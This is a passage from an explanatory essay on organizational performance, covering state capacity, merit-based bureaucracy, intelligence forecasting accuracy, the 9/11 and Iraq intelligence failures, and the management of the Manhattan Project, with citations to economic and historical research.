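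Seventeen firms in one industry are a small sample, and a multinational company would have adopted most of these practices long ago. Most of the improvement had little to do with conflicting interests, since many owners had never heard of the practices or did not believe they would be profitable. Conflict seems to have mattered more for firm size. Owners feared that outside managers would steal, and trusted only relatives with important decisions. The number of male relatives available to an owner predicted a firm's size better than the quality of its management did.

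### What a shared goal would change

Many of these losses would disappear if everyone in an organization wanted only its success. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that, in their model, an agent who shares the principal's objective makes the best choices without incentive pay, so he need not bear risk and has no reason to favour the tasks that are easiest to measure. Partners would work just as hard for a thousandth of the proceeds as for all of them. Department heads could report exact figures, and nobody would have a reason to bribe inspectors.

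Even if everyone in an organization shared the same goal, they would still not know everything they needed to. The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed *team theory*, which they set out in a 1972 book, for groups whose members share a goal but know different things. *Communication and Influence* builds on their framework to study organizations in which communicating takes effort. A division head in such a group could still press for a bad project because she sincerely overrated it, and head office would still have to guess which division had the best prospects. Patrol officers devoted to public safety would still not know which patrols prevented crime. The Indian weaving firms could have hired managers without fearing theft and grown beyond what family members could manage, but someone would still have had to show them how to keep track of their yarn.

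## State capacity and the effects of merit-based bureaucracy

Governments face many of the same problems as large firms, and some handle them much better than others. Political scientists call a government's ability to raise revenue, enforce rules and carry out its policies *state capacity*. A country with low state capacity may have good laws that few people outside the capital obey.

Hanson and Sigman, in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, divide state capacity into three parts: raising revenue, keeping order and defending borders, and administering policies and services. They treat capacity as a hidden quantity that affects many observable things, and estimate a score for each country in every year from 1960 to 2015. According to Our World in Data's *State Capacity Index* (2023), the scores combine 21 indicators.

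The simplest indicator of state capacity is tax revenue as a share of national income. To tax incomes, a government has to know who lives where and what they earn, and it needs collectors who hand over the money. But a low share can also reflect what voters want. Governments in Denmark collect well over 40% of national income, while those in the United States collect little more than a quarter, mainly because American voters want lower taxes.

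Territorial reach is harder to measure, because a government may run its capital well but barely control a distant province. To gauge it, Melissa Lee and Nan Zhang (2017) look for an excess of ages ending in 0 or 5 in census returns. Where people have little contact with the state, many have no birth certificate and give a round number as their age.

Researchers often judge the quality of officials by ratings from experts or business consultants, who may give a government high marks because its economy is booming. Others infer capacity from results such as low crime or high vaccination rates. Hanson and Sigman warn that this confuses a state that cannot do something with one that has decided not to. Brambor and colleagues, in *The Lay of the Land*, instead measure how well a state collects information, for example through regular censuses and population registers. Army size is a poor guide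 to capacity. Hanson and Sigman cite research showing that large armies are about as common in badly administered states as in well administered ones.

### How war built tax systems

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that European rulers built strong states largely because they needed money for war. Armies required taxes, taxes required collectors and records, and rulers could then use the same staff for other purposes. Europe had about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. Many that could not pay for their defence disappeared, including Poland, whose nobles could block new taxes and whose neighbours divided it between 1772 and 1795.

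Besley and Persson, in *The Origins of State Capacity*, explain why war should have this effect when other uses of public money might not. In their model, people can hide part of their income from the tax collector, and the government has to invest in advance to reduce how much they can hide. Whoever holds power next year decides how to spend the extra revenue.

Suppose two groups of equal size compete for power and each cares only about its own members. The group in power can build a tax office that will raise $100 million next year, half from each group. In peacetime, next year's rulers will spend all the money on their own members. The present rulers would gain $50 million if they were still in power and lose $50 million if they were not, so at even odds they expect to gain nothing. In wartime, either group would spend the money on defence. If that defence is worth $150 million to each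 group, the present rulers gain $100 million whoever is in power. If the tax office costs them $20 million and they have even odds of staying in power, they will build it only if they think the chance of war is above 20%. If their chance of staying in power is only 30%, the chance of war has to be above a third.

Peaceful projects that benefit everyone, such as a broad welfare state, can have the same effect. Besley and Persson also find that tax offices and courts make each other more worthwhile. Reliable courts encourage lending, which raises incomes, and a government that can tax those incomes has more reason to pay for courts.

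The history of income tax fits the theory well. Britain introduced its first income tax in the budget of 1798, during its wars with France, and the United States introduced one in 1861, during its civil war. Besley and Persson's own evidence is weaker because it consists of correlations across countries, which they call preliminary. The economic historian Mark Dincecco (2009) studied European governments' revenues from 1650 to 1913 and found that they were significantly higher where a country had a single national tax system instead of a patchwork of local ones, and where parliament could control the ruler's spending. Revolution and Napoleon's conquests brought about many of the national systems, so war sometimes built state capacity by abolishing local privileges.

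War has not had this effect everywhere. In *Blood and Debt* (2002), the sociologist Miguel Centeno argued that Latin American governments paid for their nineteenth-century wars mostly with loans and customs duties, and came out of them with debts instead of strong tax offices.

### Merit recruitment and economic growth

The German sociologist Max Weber argued in the early twentieth century that officials serve a modern economy best when the state recruits them on merit and offers them predictable, long-term careers. Evans and Rauch (1999), in *Bureaucracy and Growth*, tested this claim in 35 developing countries. They asked 126 experts ten factual questions about each country's main economic agencies, such as how many senior officials had entered by examination and how long they usually stayed. The scores ranged from 1 for Kenya to 13.5 for Singapore.

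The scores had a correlation of 0.67 with growth in income per head from 1970 to 1990. After allowing for initial income and schooling, each extra point was associated with about 16 percentage points more growth over the twenty years. For a country that would otherwise have grown by 50%, that is roughly half a percentage point a year. The scores had almost no correlation with income in 1965, so the better bureaucracies were not simply in richer countries. Countries with higher scores tended to have lower government consumption as a share of national income.

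The main weakness is that the experts answered between 1993 and 1996, when they already knew which economies had done well. Growth may also have paid for better careers in government. Evans and Rauch reply that they asked for facts, not opinions, and that bureaucracies change slowly, so the differences probably existed before 1970. But much of the relationship comes from Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, which had both high scores and very fast growth. Allowing for whatever else those four had in common cuts the estimated effect by more than half.

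Cornell, Knutsen and Teorell (2020), in *Bureaucracy and Growth*, used records going back to 1789 to test whether a country grows faster when its own bureaucracy becomes more like Weber's ideal. They concluded that comparisons between countries had "vastly overstated" the relationship. Their own estimates were mostly positive but modest, and usually too imprecise to rule out no effect. Any effect seemed stronger in recent decades, possibly because modern economies depend more on officials, or because measures of early bureaucracies are less accurate. The quality of officials probably affects growth, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

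### Better officials, better incentives or better organization

Studies of particular government tasks provide firmer evidence. Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023), in *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, analysed 16 million purchases by Russian public bodies between 2011 and 2016. They used the text of the contracts to group nearly identical goods, then compared prices. Each school, hospital or ministry buys through a procurement officer, and many officers work for several organizations. If a hospital's prices fall when it gets a new officer, and that officer's other clients also pay low prices, the officer is probably the reason.

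Officers and organizations together accounted for 39% of the variation in prices, split about equally between them. If the worst quarter of buyers had performed as well as buyers at the 75th percentile, Russia would have saved about 12% of its procurement spending, or $10 billion a year. As far as the researchers knew, all the officers received flat salaries, so bonuses don't explain the differences. The better buyers set lower maximum prices and attracted more bidders. Measures of corruption did not help predict which buyers were better. The study's design cannot show whether good officers are cleverer or just more diligent.

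The researchers also found that the best policy depends on who carries it out. Under a rule that favoured Russian manufacturers, a winning bidder who supplied foreign goods received only 85% of its bid. The rule saved 12% when the least effective quarter of buyers applied it and 0.7% when the most effective quarter did. The least effective buyers had been attracting few bidders, and the rule encouraged more local firms to compete.

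Hiring better people does not always improve the organization they join. In 1883, Congress passed the Pendleton Act, which introduced competitive exams for some federal jobs. The act covered customs districts with at least 50 employees, and *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance* (Moreira and Pérez, 2021) compares these with smaller districts before and after the reform. New hires in jobs that required exams were 11 percentage points less likely to have previously held unskilled jobs. Turnover among all employees in the reformed districts fell by 27%, but the districts collected no more revenue per dollar spent.

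One reason is that the act exempted low-paid jobs, and the share of employees in such jobs nearly doubled. District heads also remained political appointees. The customs service may have improved in ways that revenue doesn't capture, such as clearing cargo faster. Evidence from the post office suggests this was possible, since Abhay Aneja and Guo Xu (2024) found that the same reform reduced delivery errors there and increased the amount of mail handled per worker. The gains were largest in election years, when unreformed offices lost experienced staff, so they probably came more from keeping staff than from hiring cleverer people.

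Recruitment at the top may matter more. In a 2025 study of Chile's public hospitals, Pablo Muñoz and Cristóbal Otero found that deaths fell by about 8% after the government began to choose chief executives by open competition and pay them more. The reform replaced many doctors who had no management training with people who had studied management. The gains came mainly from hospitals that had recruited stronger candidates, which suggests that they weren't simply the result of better-paid executives working harder.

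The clearest evidence on incentives comes from *The Costs of Patronage* (Xu, 2018), which studied the governors of 70 British colonies between 1854 and 1966. Until 1930, the Secretary of State in London could appoint and promote governors as he liked. Governors served fixed six-year terms, so a change of Secretary of State could give a governor, mid-term, a superior who was a relative or had been to the same school. *The costs of public sector patronage*, Xu's summary for Microeconomic Insights, reports that a governor raised 4% less revenue a year while he had such a connection than when he governed the same colony without one. Most of the loss came from tax exemptions for settler elites. The difference disappeared after a reform in 1930 limited the Secretary of State's discretion.

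A governor's intelligence does not change when the minister does, so the 4% must come from incentives or from how London treated him. Xu's later paper, *The colonial origins of fiscal capacity* (2019), finds that countries that had more of these well-connected governors still have weaker tax systems. That result is less certain because the countries differ in many other ways.

Stricter supervision can make a bureaucracy less effective. Rasul and Rogger (2013), in *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, used engineers' assessments of 4,700 projects run by Nigeria's civil service, 38% of which never started. Organizations that gave officials more autonomy completed more of their projects. Completion rates were 14% lower where the use of incentives and monitoring was one standard deviation higher. Rasul and Rogger suggest that the incentives were poorly suited to officials with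 several duties, the problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom described. The correlation may also arise because managers monitor officials more closely when projects are already failing.

Oriana Bandiera and three colleagues (2021) ran an experiment with about 600 procurement officers in Punjab, Pakistan, giving randomly chosen officers more freedom to buy without prior approval. Prices fell by 9% with no loss of quality. The gain was largest where auditors had been holding up approvals until the end of the financial year. Performance pay had little effect, except where auditors approved purchases promptly. The officers were the same people, so nearly all the improvement came from changing who could make decisions.

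The effects of organization can also outlast the state that created it. Dell, Lane and Querubin (2018), in *The Historical State, Local Collective Action, and Economic Development in Vietnam*, compared villages within 25 kilometres of an old boundary in southern Vietnam. Dai Viet, a centralized state on the Chinese model, organized the villages to the east in 1698. Those to the west remained on the edge of the Khmer (Cambodian) empire until the early nineteenth century, and peasants there paid tribute to powerful patrons. Soil, climate and early settlers were similar on both sides. Today, households on the Dai Viet side consume about a third more, and adults have almost one more year of schooling.

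Dai Viet chose its senior officials by examination, but very few of them came from this region, and Dell and colleagues think village government was more important. The state told each village how much tax and how many soldiers it owed, and an elected council decided who would provide them. The central government did not have to know each household's circumstances, because neighbours already did. This is close to Hayek's argument about local knowledge, except that the villages used that knowledge to meet a government's demands. Around 1970, long after colonial rule had abolished this system of village government, people on the Dai Viet side were nearly twice as likely to belong to local civic organizations.

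Nobody has isolated the effect of officials' intelligence as cleanly as the Pakistani experiment isolated the effect of authority. Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi (2013) addressed part of this question. When Mexico's government advertised jobs at randomly varied salaries, they found that higher pay attracted applicants with higher IQs. But they studied recruitment, so their results do not show how much more those applicants would have achieved in the job.

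### Imperial China and the First Opium War

China ran the longest and largest experiment in choosing officials for their ability. Its emperors used written examinations for some 1,300 years, until 1905. In the early nineteenth century, under the Qing dynasty, about two million men sat the local tests in a typical round, and about 240 earned the highest degree every three years. The examinations tested knowledge of the Confucian classics and skill at a rigid form of essay. If they had measured ability perfectly, these 240 would all have been more than 3.6 standard deviations above the average candidate. The Qing also sold degrees and offices when they needed money.

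Britain had no comparable system in 1839, when it went to war with China after a Chinese official destroyed British merchants' opium. Most British civil servants owed their posts to patronage, and many army officers had bought their commissions. Britain adopted open examinations for most of its home civil service only in 1870, partly on the Chinese model. Britain won the war easily, although it had about 27 million people and China had about 410 million. In 1842 China gave up Hong Kong, opened five ports and agreed to pay 21 million silver dollars.

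Weapons explain much of the result. British steamships could tow warships up rivers against wind and current, and Chinese forts had few guns that could stop them. But the British state was also better at raising revenue. It collected about £50 million a year, while the Qing recorded revenue of about 40 million taels of silver, worth roughly £13 million. Britain raised nearly four times as much from a fifteenth of the population. Chinese officials also collected large unofficial fees, but little of that money was available for war.

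The economist Tuan-Hwee Sng (2014) attributes China's low taxes partly to the size of the empire. The emperor could not watch distant officials closely enough to stop them from taking money for themselves. Raising official taxes on top of what they took might have provoked a revolt, so he kept taxes low. The country had only about 1,300 county magistrates, or one for every 300,000 people, and they depended on clerks who lived off fees. In Sng's account, officials became harder to control as the state grew, which limited how much of its population the state could put to use.

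The army had the same difficulty. The Qing had fifteen times Britain's population and about 800,000 soldiers on paper, but spread them among garrisons across the empire, while Britain could move its much smaller force along the coast. In July 1842, nearly 7,000 British and Indian troops attacked Zhenjiang, a vital junction where the Grand Canal carried grain north from the Yangtze, and faced fewer than 5,000 defenders.

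False reports made China's defence worse. In 1841 Yishan, the commander at Canton, agreed to pay the British 6 million dollars to spare the city, then told the emperor that the British had begged for permission to trade. British ministers also had trouble controlling their agents, since letters took months to arrive. They dismissed Charles Elliot, their representative in China, for accepting much less than they had told him to demand. But British commanders could win battles without waiting for instructions from London.

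The war is weak evidence against choosing officials by examination. The same system had served the Qing well enough in the 1750s, when they conquered a large part of Central Asia. Britain might have won by more with better officials, and parts of its state already used examinations. Naval officers had to pass one before promotion to lieutenant. Excise officers, who collected taxes on goods such as beer, also had to pass one, and their superiors moved them between districts to prevent collusion. China's system also had purposes besides efficiency. Ying Bai and Ruixue Jia (2016) found that after the government abolished the examinations, more people joined revolutionary groups in places that had had larger quotas of successful candidates. The examinations had apparently helped to keep ambitious men loyal.

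### Do more capable states win wars?

Data on many wars suggest that state capacity helps states win, though how much depends on the period and the kind of war. Nicola Gennaioli and Hans-Joachim Voth (2015) examined 374 battles in early modern Europe and found that revenue mattered more for victory as cannon, fortresses and standing armies made war more expensive. Winning also brings territory and taxpayers, so some of the link may exist because victory raises revenue.

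The size of a country's economy is a poor predictor of whether it will win a war. The political scientist Michael Beckley (2018) multiplied each country's total output by its output per head, to allow for the resources that a large, poor population consumes. This measure predicted the winners of wars and disputes better than total output did. On Maddison's estimates, China's economy was about four times as large as Britain's in 1850, but Beckley's measure puts the two countries about level. Even near-equality would not have predicted Britain's one-sided victories in the Opium Wars, so the measure still leaves out something important.

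A large advantage does not guarantee victory either. Ivan Arreguín-Toft (2001) studied wars since 1800 in which one side had at least five times the other's armed forces and population. The stronger side won about 71% of these wars, but only 45% of those fought between 1950 and 1998. He argues that weaker sides often win by avoiding open battle, as guerrillas do. They may also care more about the result, because they are fighting for survival and their enemy is not. These figures probably understate the value of strength, because weak states that expect to lose often give in without a fight, and a list of wars leaves those cases out.

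## Intelligence agencies and the accuracy of large analytic staffs

An intelligence agency mostly produces judgements, whereas an army also needs weapons and supplies. Agencies choose their staff carefully, read other governments' secrets and spend a great deal. If pooling many able minds greatly improved judgement, we should see the effect in the accuracy of their forecasts.

Congress appropriated $101.1 billion for American intelligence in fiscal 2025, according to *IC Budget*, a table from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's 18 intelligence organizations. For fiscal 2027, the government has requested $81.9 billion for the national programme (ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program*, 2026) and $50.0 billion for the military one (the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence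 Program Budget Request*). Total staff numbers are secret, but a budget document that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 put the total at about 107,000, and the National Research Council estimated in 2011 that roughly 20,000 were analysts. Much of the money goes on satellites and interception, so the agencies spend far less on analysis than their total budget.

### Scoring analysts' forecasts

Most intelligence organizations do not track how accurate their forecasts are, as Mandel and Irwin (2021) point out in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*. A Canadian government unit was an exception. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that its 15 analysts for the Middle East and Africa wrote between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had given each one a probability, such as a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would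 start a war within six months. Outside experts then checked what had happened.

The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. They were also good at *discrimination*, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Their forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. *Calibration* means that events given a 75% chance, for example, happen 75% of the time. The analysts were typically off by about 13 percentage points, mostly because they were too cautious. Mandel and Barnes found that a formula that made every forecast more extreme, turning 75% into 92%, would have cut this error to about 4 points.

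About a fifth of the numerical forecasts were too vague to score, but counting them as partly right or as toss-ups made little difference. A bigger problem is that the analysts chose what to forecast, and some forecasts are usually easy to get right, such as that two countries will not go to war within six months. Tetlock's experts answered set questions, so the two results are not directly comparable. A later study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), found similar accuracy in 2,013 forecasts that used words such as "likely" instead of numbers. Managers and other experts reviewed the analysts' drafts, but 15 people are still a small team, so good forecasting evidently does not require a staff of thousands.

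American reports did worse in a smaller study. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) examined 99 forecasts from 41 reports, each giving the consensus of experts from several agencies. The reports expressed their forecasts in words, so five experienced analysts estimated the probabilities they implied. Those estimates were off by 42 percentage points on average. An internal *prediction market*, in which employees across the agencies bet points on the same questions, was off by 30. The five analysts' own estimates, made before they read the reports, were off by 37.

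In *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, Mandel objected that the reports' apparent accuracy depended on who was reading them. Readers who were poor forecasters also tended to infer poor forecasts from the reports. On about a quarter of the questions with more than one reader, the readers' estimates differed by at least 50 points. But if the wording left that much room for interpretation, the reports were failing to convey what their authors thought.

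### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 the agencies' research funder, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), started a four-year tournament to find better ways of combining forecasts. Five research groups recruited volunteers to answer the same questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, which had more than 2,000 forecasters in its first year.

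The project also ran experiments on its volunteers, described in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014). It gave randomly chosen volunteers 45 minutes of training in probability, including advice to check how often similar events had happened before. It also randomly assigned some volunteers to teams that shared information online. After the first year, it put the 60 best performers, the top 2%, into five teams of "superforecasters".

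The table shows average *Brier scores* in the second year for forecasts made at different stages while a question was open. The score adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and the outcome, so a perfect forecast scores 0, and always answering 50% to a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
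| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

These teams did better than the committees in hidden-profile experiments, perhaps because they worked together for months and were taught how to criticize each other's reasoning. The superforecasters' scores did not fall back towards the average in the second year, as they would have if their first-year success had been only luck. But the superforecasters also had better teammates and a flattering title, so selection may not explain their whole lead.

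The largest gain came from how the project combined forecasts. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) credits recruitment, training and collaboration with gains of about 10% each, and better aggregation with a further 35% over a simple average. The best algorithms gave more weight to people with good records, then moved the result towards 0 or 100%.

Suppose two people start from even odds, and each finds a different piece of evidence that justifies a forecast of 70%. If the two pieces are independent, together they justify about 84%, but the average of the two forecasts is 70%. If both people just read the same article, 70% is right. Making the average forecast more extreme therefore helps only when people know different things, which also makes a group's effective size larger.

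### The claim that amateurs beat analysts by 30%

In November 2013 the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius reported that the project's top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst with access to intercepts and other secrets. He attributed the figure to a participant in the project. Other newspapers repeated it, including *The Washington Times* (2014), which described the contest as one between average people and intelligence analysts.

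The closest thing to published support is a later study by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and colleagues. It covered 139 questions from 2013 and 2014, fewer than a fifth of which had closed when Ignatius wrote. The project's best method had a Brier score 34.7% lower than that of the agencies' internal prediction market. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company that grew out of the project, explain that this method pooled forecasts from ordinary volunteers and superforecasters. They say no data exist on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst.

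*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) argues that much of the gap may come from how each side combined its forecasts. The project's own prediction market did about as well as the agencies' market, and a plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. Goldstein's team also chose the project's best method after seeing the results, although several other methods came within 2% of it. The analysts had other work to do, and may have been answering questions far from their own specialities.

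The near tie between the two markets is the more informative result because it suggests that classified information added little on these questions. But the agencies typically used news reports to determine the outcomes of such questions, so outsiders could follow the events too. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment concedes in Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’* that its forecasts add little when public information is scarce.

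AI models have been catching up with human forecasters. In early 2025, a team of professionals comfortably beat the AI entrants in a contest run by the forecasting site Metaculus. That October, superforecasters still outperformed the best model on the Forecasting Research Institute's own test, but the institute projected that models would match them around late 2026. Pooling helps models too. *Foresight Arena* (2026) describes an earlier tournament in which the combined forecasts of twelve models were about as accurate as those of 925 people, and *Programming Prescience* (2026) says that pooled models can at least rival human crowds.

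### The attacks of 11 September 2001

Good average accuracy is of little value if an agency misses the event that matters most. Before al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001, several parts of the American government had useful clues that did not reach the people who needed them.

In January 2000 the CIA tracked a group of suspected al-Qaeda members to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur and learned that one of them, Khalid al-Mihdhar, had an American visa. In March it learned that another, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. According to the 9/11 Commission's official report (2004), the CIA did not put the men on a watchlist until late August 2001. By then both had lived in San Diego under their own names.

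The FBI gave the search for al-Mihdhar to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. A more experienced agent, who was already investigating al-Qaeda's bombing of the destroyer USS *Cole*, asked to help. Headquarters told him that the rules separating intelligence work from criminal investigations forbade it, but the 9/11 Commission found that staff had misunderstood the rules. Al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi were among the hijackers of the plane that hit the Pentagon.

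The FBI also failed to connect clues that its own agents had found. In July 2001 an agent in Phoenix warned that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. In August, agents in Minneapolis detained Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student they suspected of planning a hijacking. They had not seen the Phoenix warning. The CIA's director heard about Moussaoui within days, but the FBI's acting director did not hear about him until after the attacks.

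Nearly everyone involved wanted to prevent an attack, so most of this loss came from the difficulty of coordinating. Doubling the number of analysts at either agency would have helped little if the new analysts could not see the other agency's files. Agencies have a good reason to restrict access, since every additional reader might be a spy. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent arrested in February 2001, had sold secrets to Moscow on and off since 1979. After the attacks the government shared files more widely, and in 2010 Chelsea Manning, a junior army analyst, copied about 250,000 diplomatic cables and gave them to WikiLeaks.

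The commission listed ten missed opportunities to disrupt the plot but said nobody could know whether taking them would have stopped it. The commission considered lack of imagination the most important failure. The clues are also far clearer in hindsight than they were among the many other warnings that summer. Congress responded by creating ODNI to make the agencies work together, which added another layer of staff. In July 2026 ODNI's acting head announced a 30% cut in its workforce, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*.

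### The 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons

Analysts at different agencies had shared assumptions about Iraq as well as plenty of information. In October 2002 they said in a National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative kind of joint report, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

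The Senate Intelligence Committee's inquiry (2004) blamed a collective presumption that Iraq had active weapons programmes. Iraq had hidden such programmes before, and in 1991 its nuclear work proved more advanced than the agencies had thought. Analysts therefore tended to treat missing evidence as a sign of concealment. The committee also criticized "layering", in which analysts built new judgements on old ones without carrying over the doubts. For example, a conclusion that depends on three independent judgements, each 80% likely, has a 51% chance of being right, but an analyst who treats the first two as settled will put it at 80%.

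In 2005 a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported that the judgement on Iraq's biological weapons rested almost entirely on one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball. He had invented his account of mobile weapons laboratories. American intelligence circulated about 100 reports of what he said, but together they were no more reliable than he was. Similarly, analysts who share assumptions tend to make the same errors. By the formula for effective team size, 20 analysts whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 provide as much information as 1.1 independent ones.

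Some specialists did disagree with the CIA, which believed that 60,000 aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for enriching uranium. Centrifuge experts at the Department of Energy correctly thought the tubes were more likely to be for rockets, but the department still accepted on other grounds that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau, one of the smallest agencies, declined to endorse that judgement.

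Neither inquiry found that officials had pressured analysts into changing their conclusions, though the Silberman–Robb commission said the climate had not encouraged scepticism. Paul Pillar, then the senior intelligence officer for the Middle East, has argued that analysts knew which answers the government wanted. If so, some of the error came from the same incentives that lead employees elsewhere to tell bosses what they want to hear.

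### Secret successes and deliberate deception

Defenders of the agencies reply that failures become public while successes stay secret. In *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, Friedman and Zeckhauser note that many scholars and officials think critics have generalized from a handful of cases. They add that nobody can check this because the American agencies do not systematically score their estimates. The Canadian results support the defenders, since Mandel and Barnes scored routine forecasts as well as famous ones. But secrecy can hide mistakes too, and even a well-known success can be mixed. American agencies warned for months that Russia would invade Ukraine, as it did in February 2022, but they also thought Kyiv might fall within days.

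An agency's good warning can also be recorded as a false alarm if the government acts on it, for example by moving troops, and prevents the attack.

Unlike weather forecasters, intelligence agencies also have opponents who work to mislead them. An agency that hires more analysts may not become more accurate if its rivals assign more people to hiding their activities. Rivals can also learn from the agency's successes. In 1995 American satellites photographed India preparing for a nuclear test, and the US ambassador used the pictures to press the Indian government to call it off. Indian officials learned from this what the satellites could see. In 1998 they concealed their preparations, and the tests surprised the US government.

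## The Manhattan Project, Apollo and other concentrated efforts

Twice in the twentieth century, the United States gave a huge number of engineers a single goal and nearly all the money they asked for. Unlike intelligence analysts, these engineers weren't studying people who tried to mislead them. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs by 1945, and the Apollo programme landed people on the Moon in 1969. People who think that enough pooled effort can solve almost any technical problem usually cite one or both projects.

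### How large the projects were

The dates, original costs and spending shares in the table come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. Wellerstein's *The Manhattan Project* puts the cost of the bomb at $30 billion to $50 billion in today's money. For Apollo, *Budget of NASA* converts the $25.4 billion that NASA reported in 1973 into $187 billion at 2024 prices. Dreier's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (2026) gives about $290 billion at 2025 prices for the period up to the first landing. The Apollo figures differ partly because they adjust for inflation in different ways.

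| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 1942–1946 | 1960–1973 |
| Cost at the time | $2.2 billion | $19.4 billion |
| Cost in today's money | $30–50 billion | $187–290 billion |
| Share of GDP in the peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Share of federal spending in the peak year | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Peak workforce | 125,310 | about 409,000 (all of NASA and its contractors) |

Most of the people on the Manhattan Project did not work on physics. The historian Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, used the project's records to trace its growth from almost nothing in 1942 to its peak in June 1944. He estimates that it took about 485,000 people in all to produce the wartime bombs, counting those who left and their replacements. At Hanford in Washington state, where the project made plutonium, a fifth of the construction workers left every month. His chart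 of contractors' staff shows a couple of thousand people at most at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. By August 1945 about 1,800 soldiers with technical skills also worked there.

Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* shows that about 84% of the money spent by the end of 1945 went to Hanford and the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which produced the material for the bombs. Los Alamos received 4%, and other research and development another 4%. At Oak Ridge, young women with no scientific training ran many of the machines that separated uranium. Kenneth Nichols, the colonel in charge there, recalled that they produced more than the physicists who had developed the machines, because the physicists kept stopping to investigate every small fluctuation.

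Apollo needed more engineers than the Manhattan Project, but its contractors also employed welders, machinists and the seamstresses who sewed the spacesuits. Total headcount is therefore a poor measure of how much thinking went into either project.

### Several routes to the same material

A bomb needed either plutonium, which has to be made in a reactor, or uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest. According to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010), the US Energy Department's official history, scientists reviewed four methods of producing these materials in May 1942 and could not tell which was best, so they recommended pursuing all four. Six months later the project's leaders dropped one of them, the centrifuge, because its parts kept failing, and took the other three straight to full-scale production.

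Trying three methods was more likely to succeed than trying one, and trying them one after another could have taken three times as long. No uranium method proved good enough alone, so the project passed uranium through three plants in turn, including one that used a process the Navy had developed. As Wellerstein describes, the first plant raised the share of uranium-235 from 0.72% to 0.86%, the second raised it to 23%, and the third to 84%. That uranium went into the Hiroshima bomb, and plutonium from Hanford went into the Nagasaki bomb.

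The Manhattan Project spent heavily on duplicated work. Its electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge cost $478 million, a quarter of the project's spending, and most of it had closed by the end of 1946 because another method was cheaper.

Skipping pilot plants saved time too, but engineers then had to find the faults in the real factory. When the electromagnetic plant started up in late 1943, tanks leaked, welds failed and rust shorted out the magnets. Its first four production lines did not run together until April 1944, four months late. Building a pilot plant first might well have taken longer than those four months.

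### One person in charge

In September 1942 the Army put Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, in charge of the whole project. Within two days he moved to buy the Tennessee site, which his predecessor had wanted to study further, and obtained a higher priority for materials. He answered to a committee of three. When copper ran short, the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind the magnets. According to the Manhattan District's history of its personnel, the government made other employers release machinists and toolmakers, even when those employers protested that their war work was urgent too.

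This arrangement cut the time that large organizations spend negotiating between departments, but everyone with a favourite method now lobbied Groves. Ernest Lawrence, the physicist behind the electromagnetic plant, persuaded him to double its size and later pressed for more. Other war programmes lost workers and materials to the project, and its budget had few checks. Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project*, notes that President Roosevelt approved the expanded project on an estimate of $400 million, a fifth of the final figure, and that officials kept Congress from asking questions. He adds that secrecy also hid a change of purpose, from deterring a German bomb to using an American one on Japan.

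Groves limited what most employees could know, which reduced communication and the risk of leaks, although the Soviet Union still had spies inside the project. The limits also kept people from sharing useful knowledge, as similar limits did at the CIA and FBI before September 2001. The Navy had been working on its own way of enriching uranium, and Groves did not know how far it had got until Robert Oppenheimer, the head of Los Alamos, wrote to him in April 1944.

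### Systems management and all-up testing

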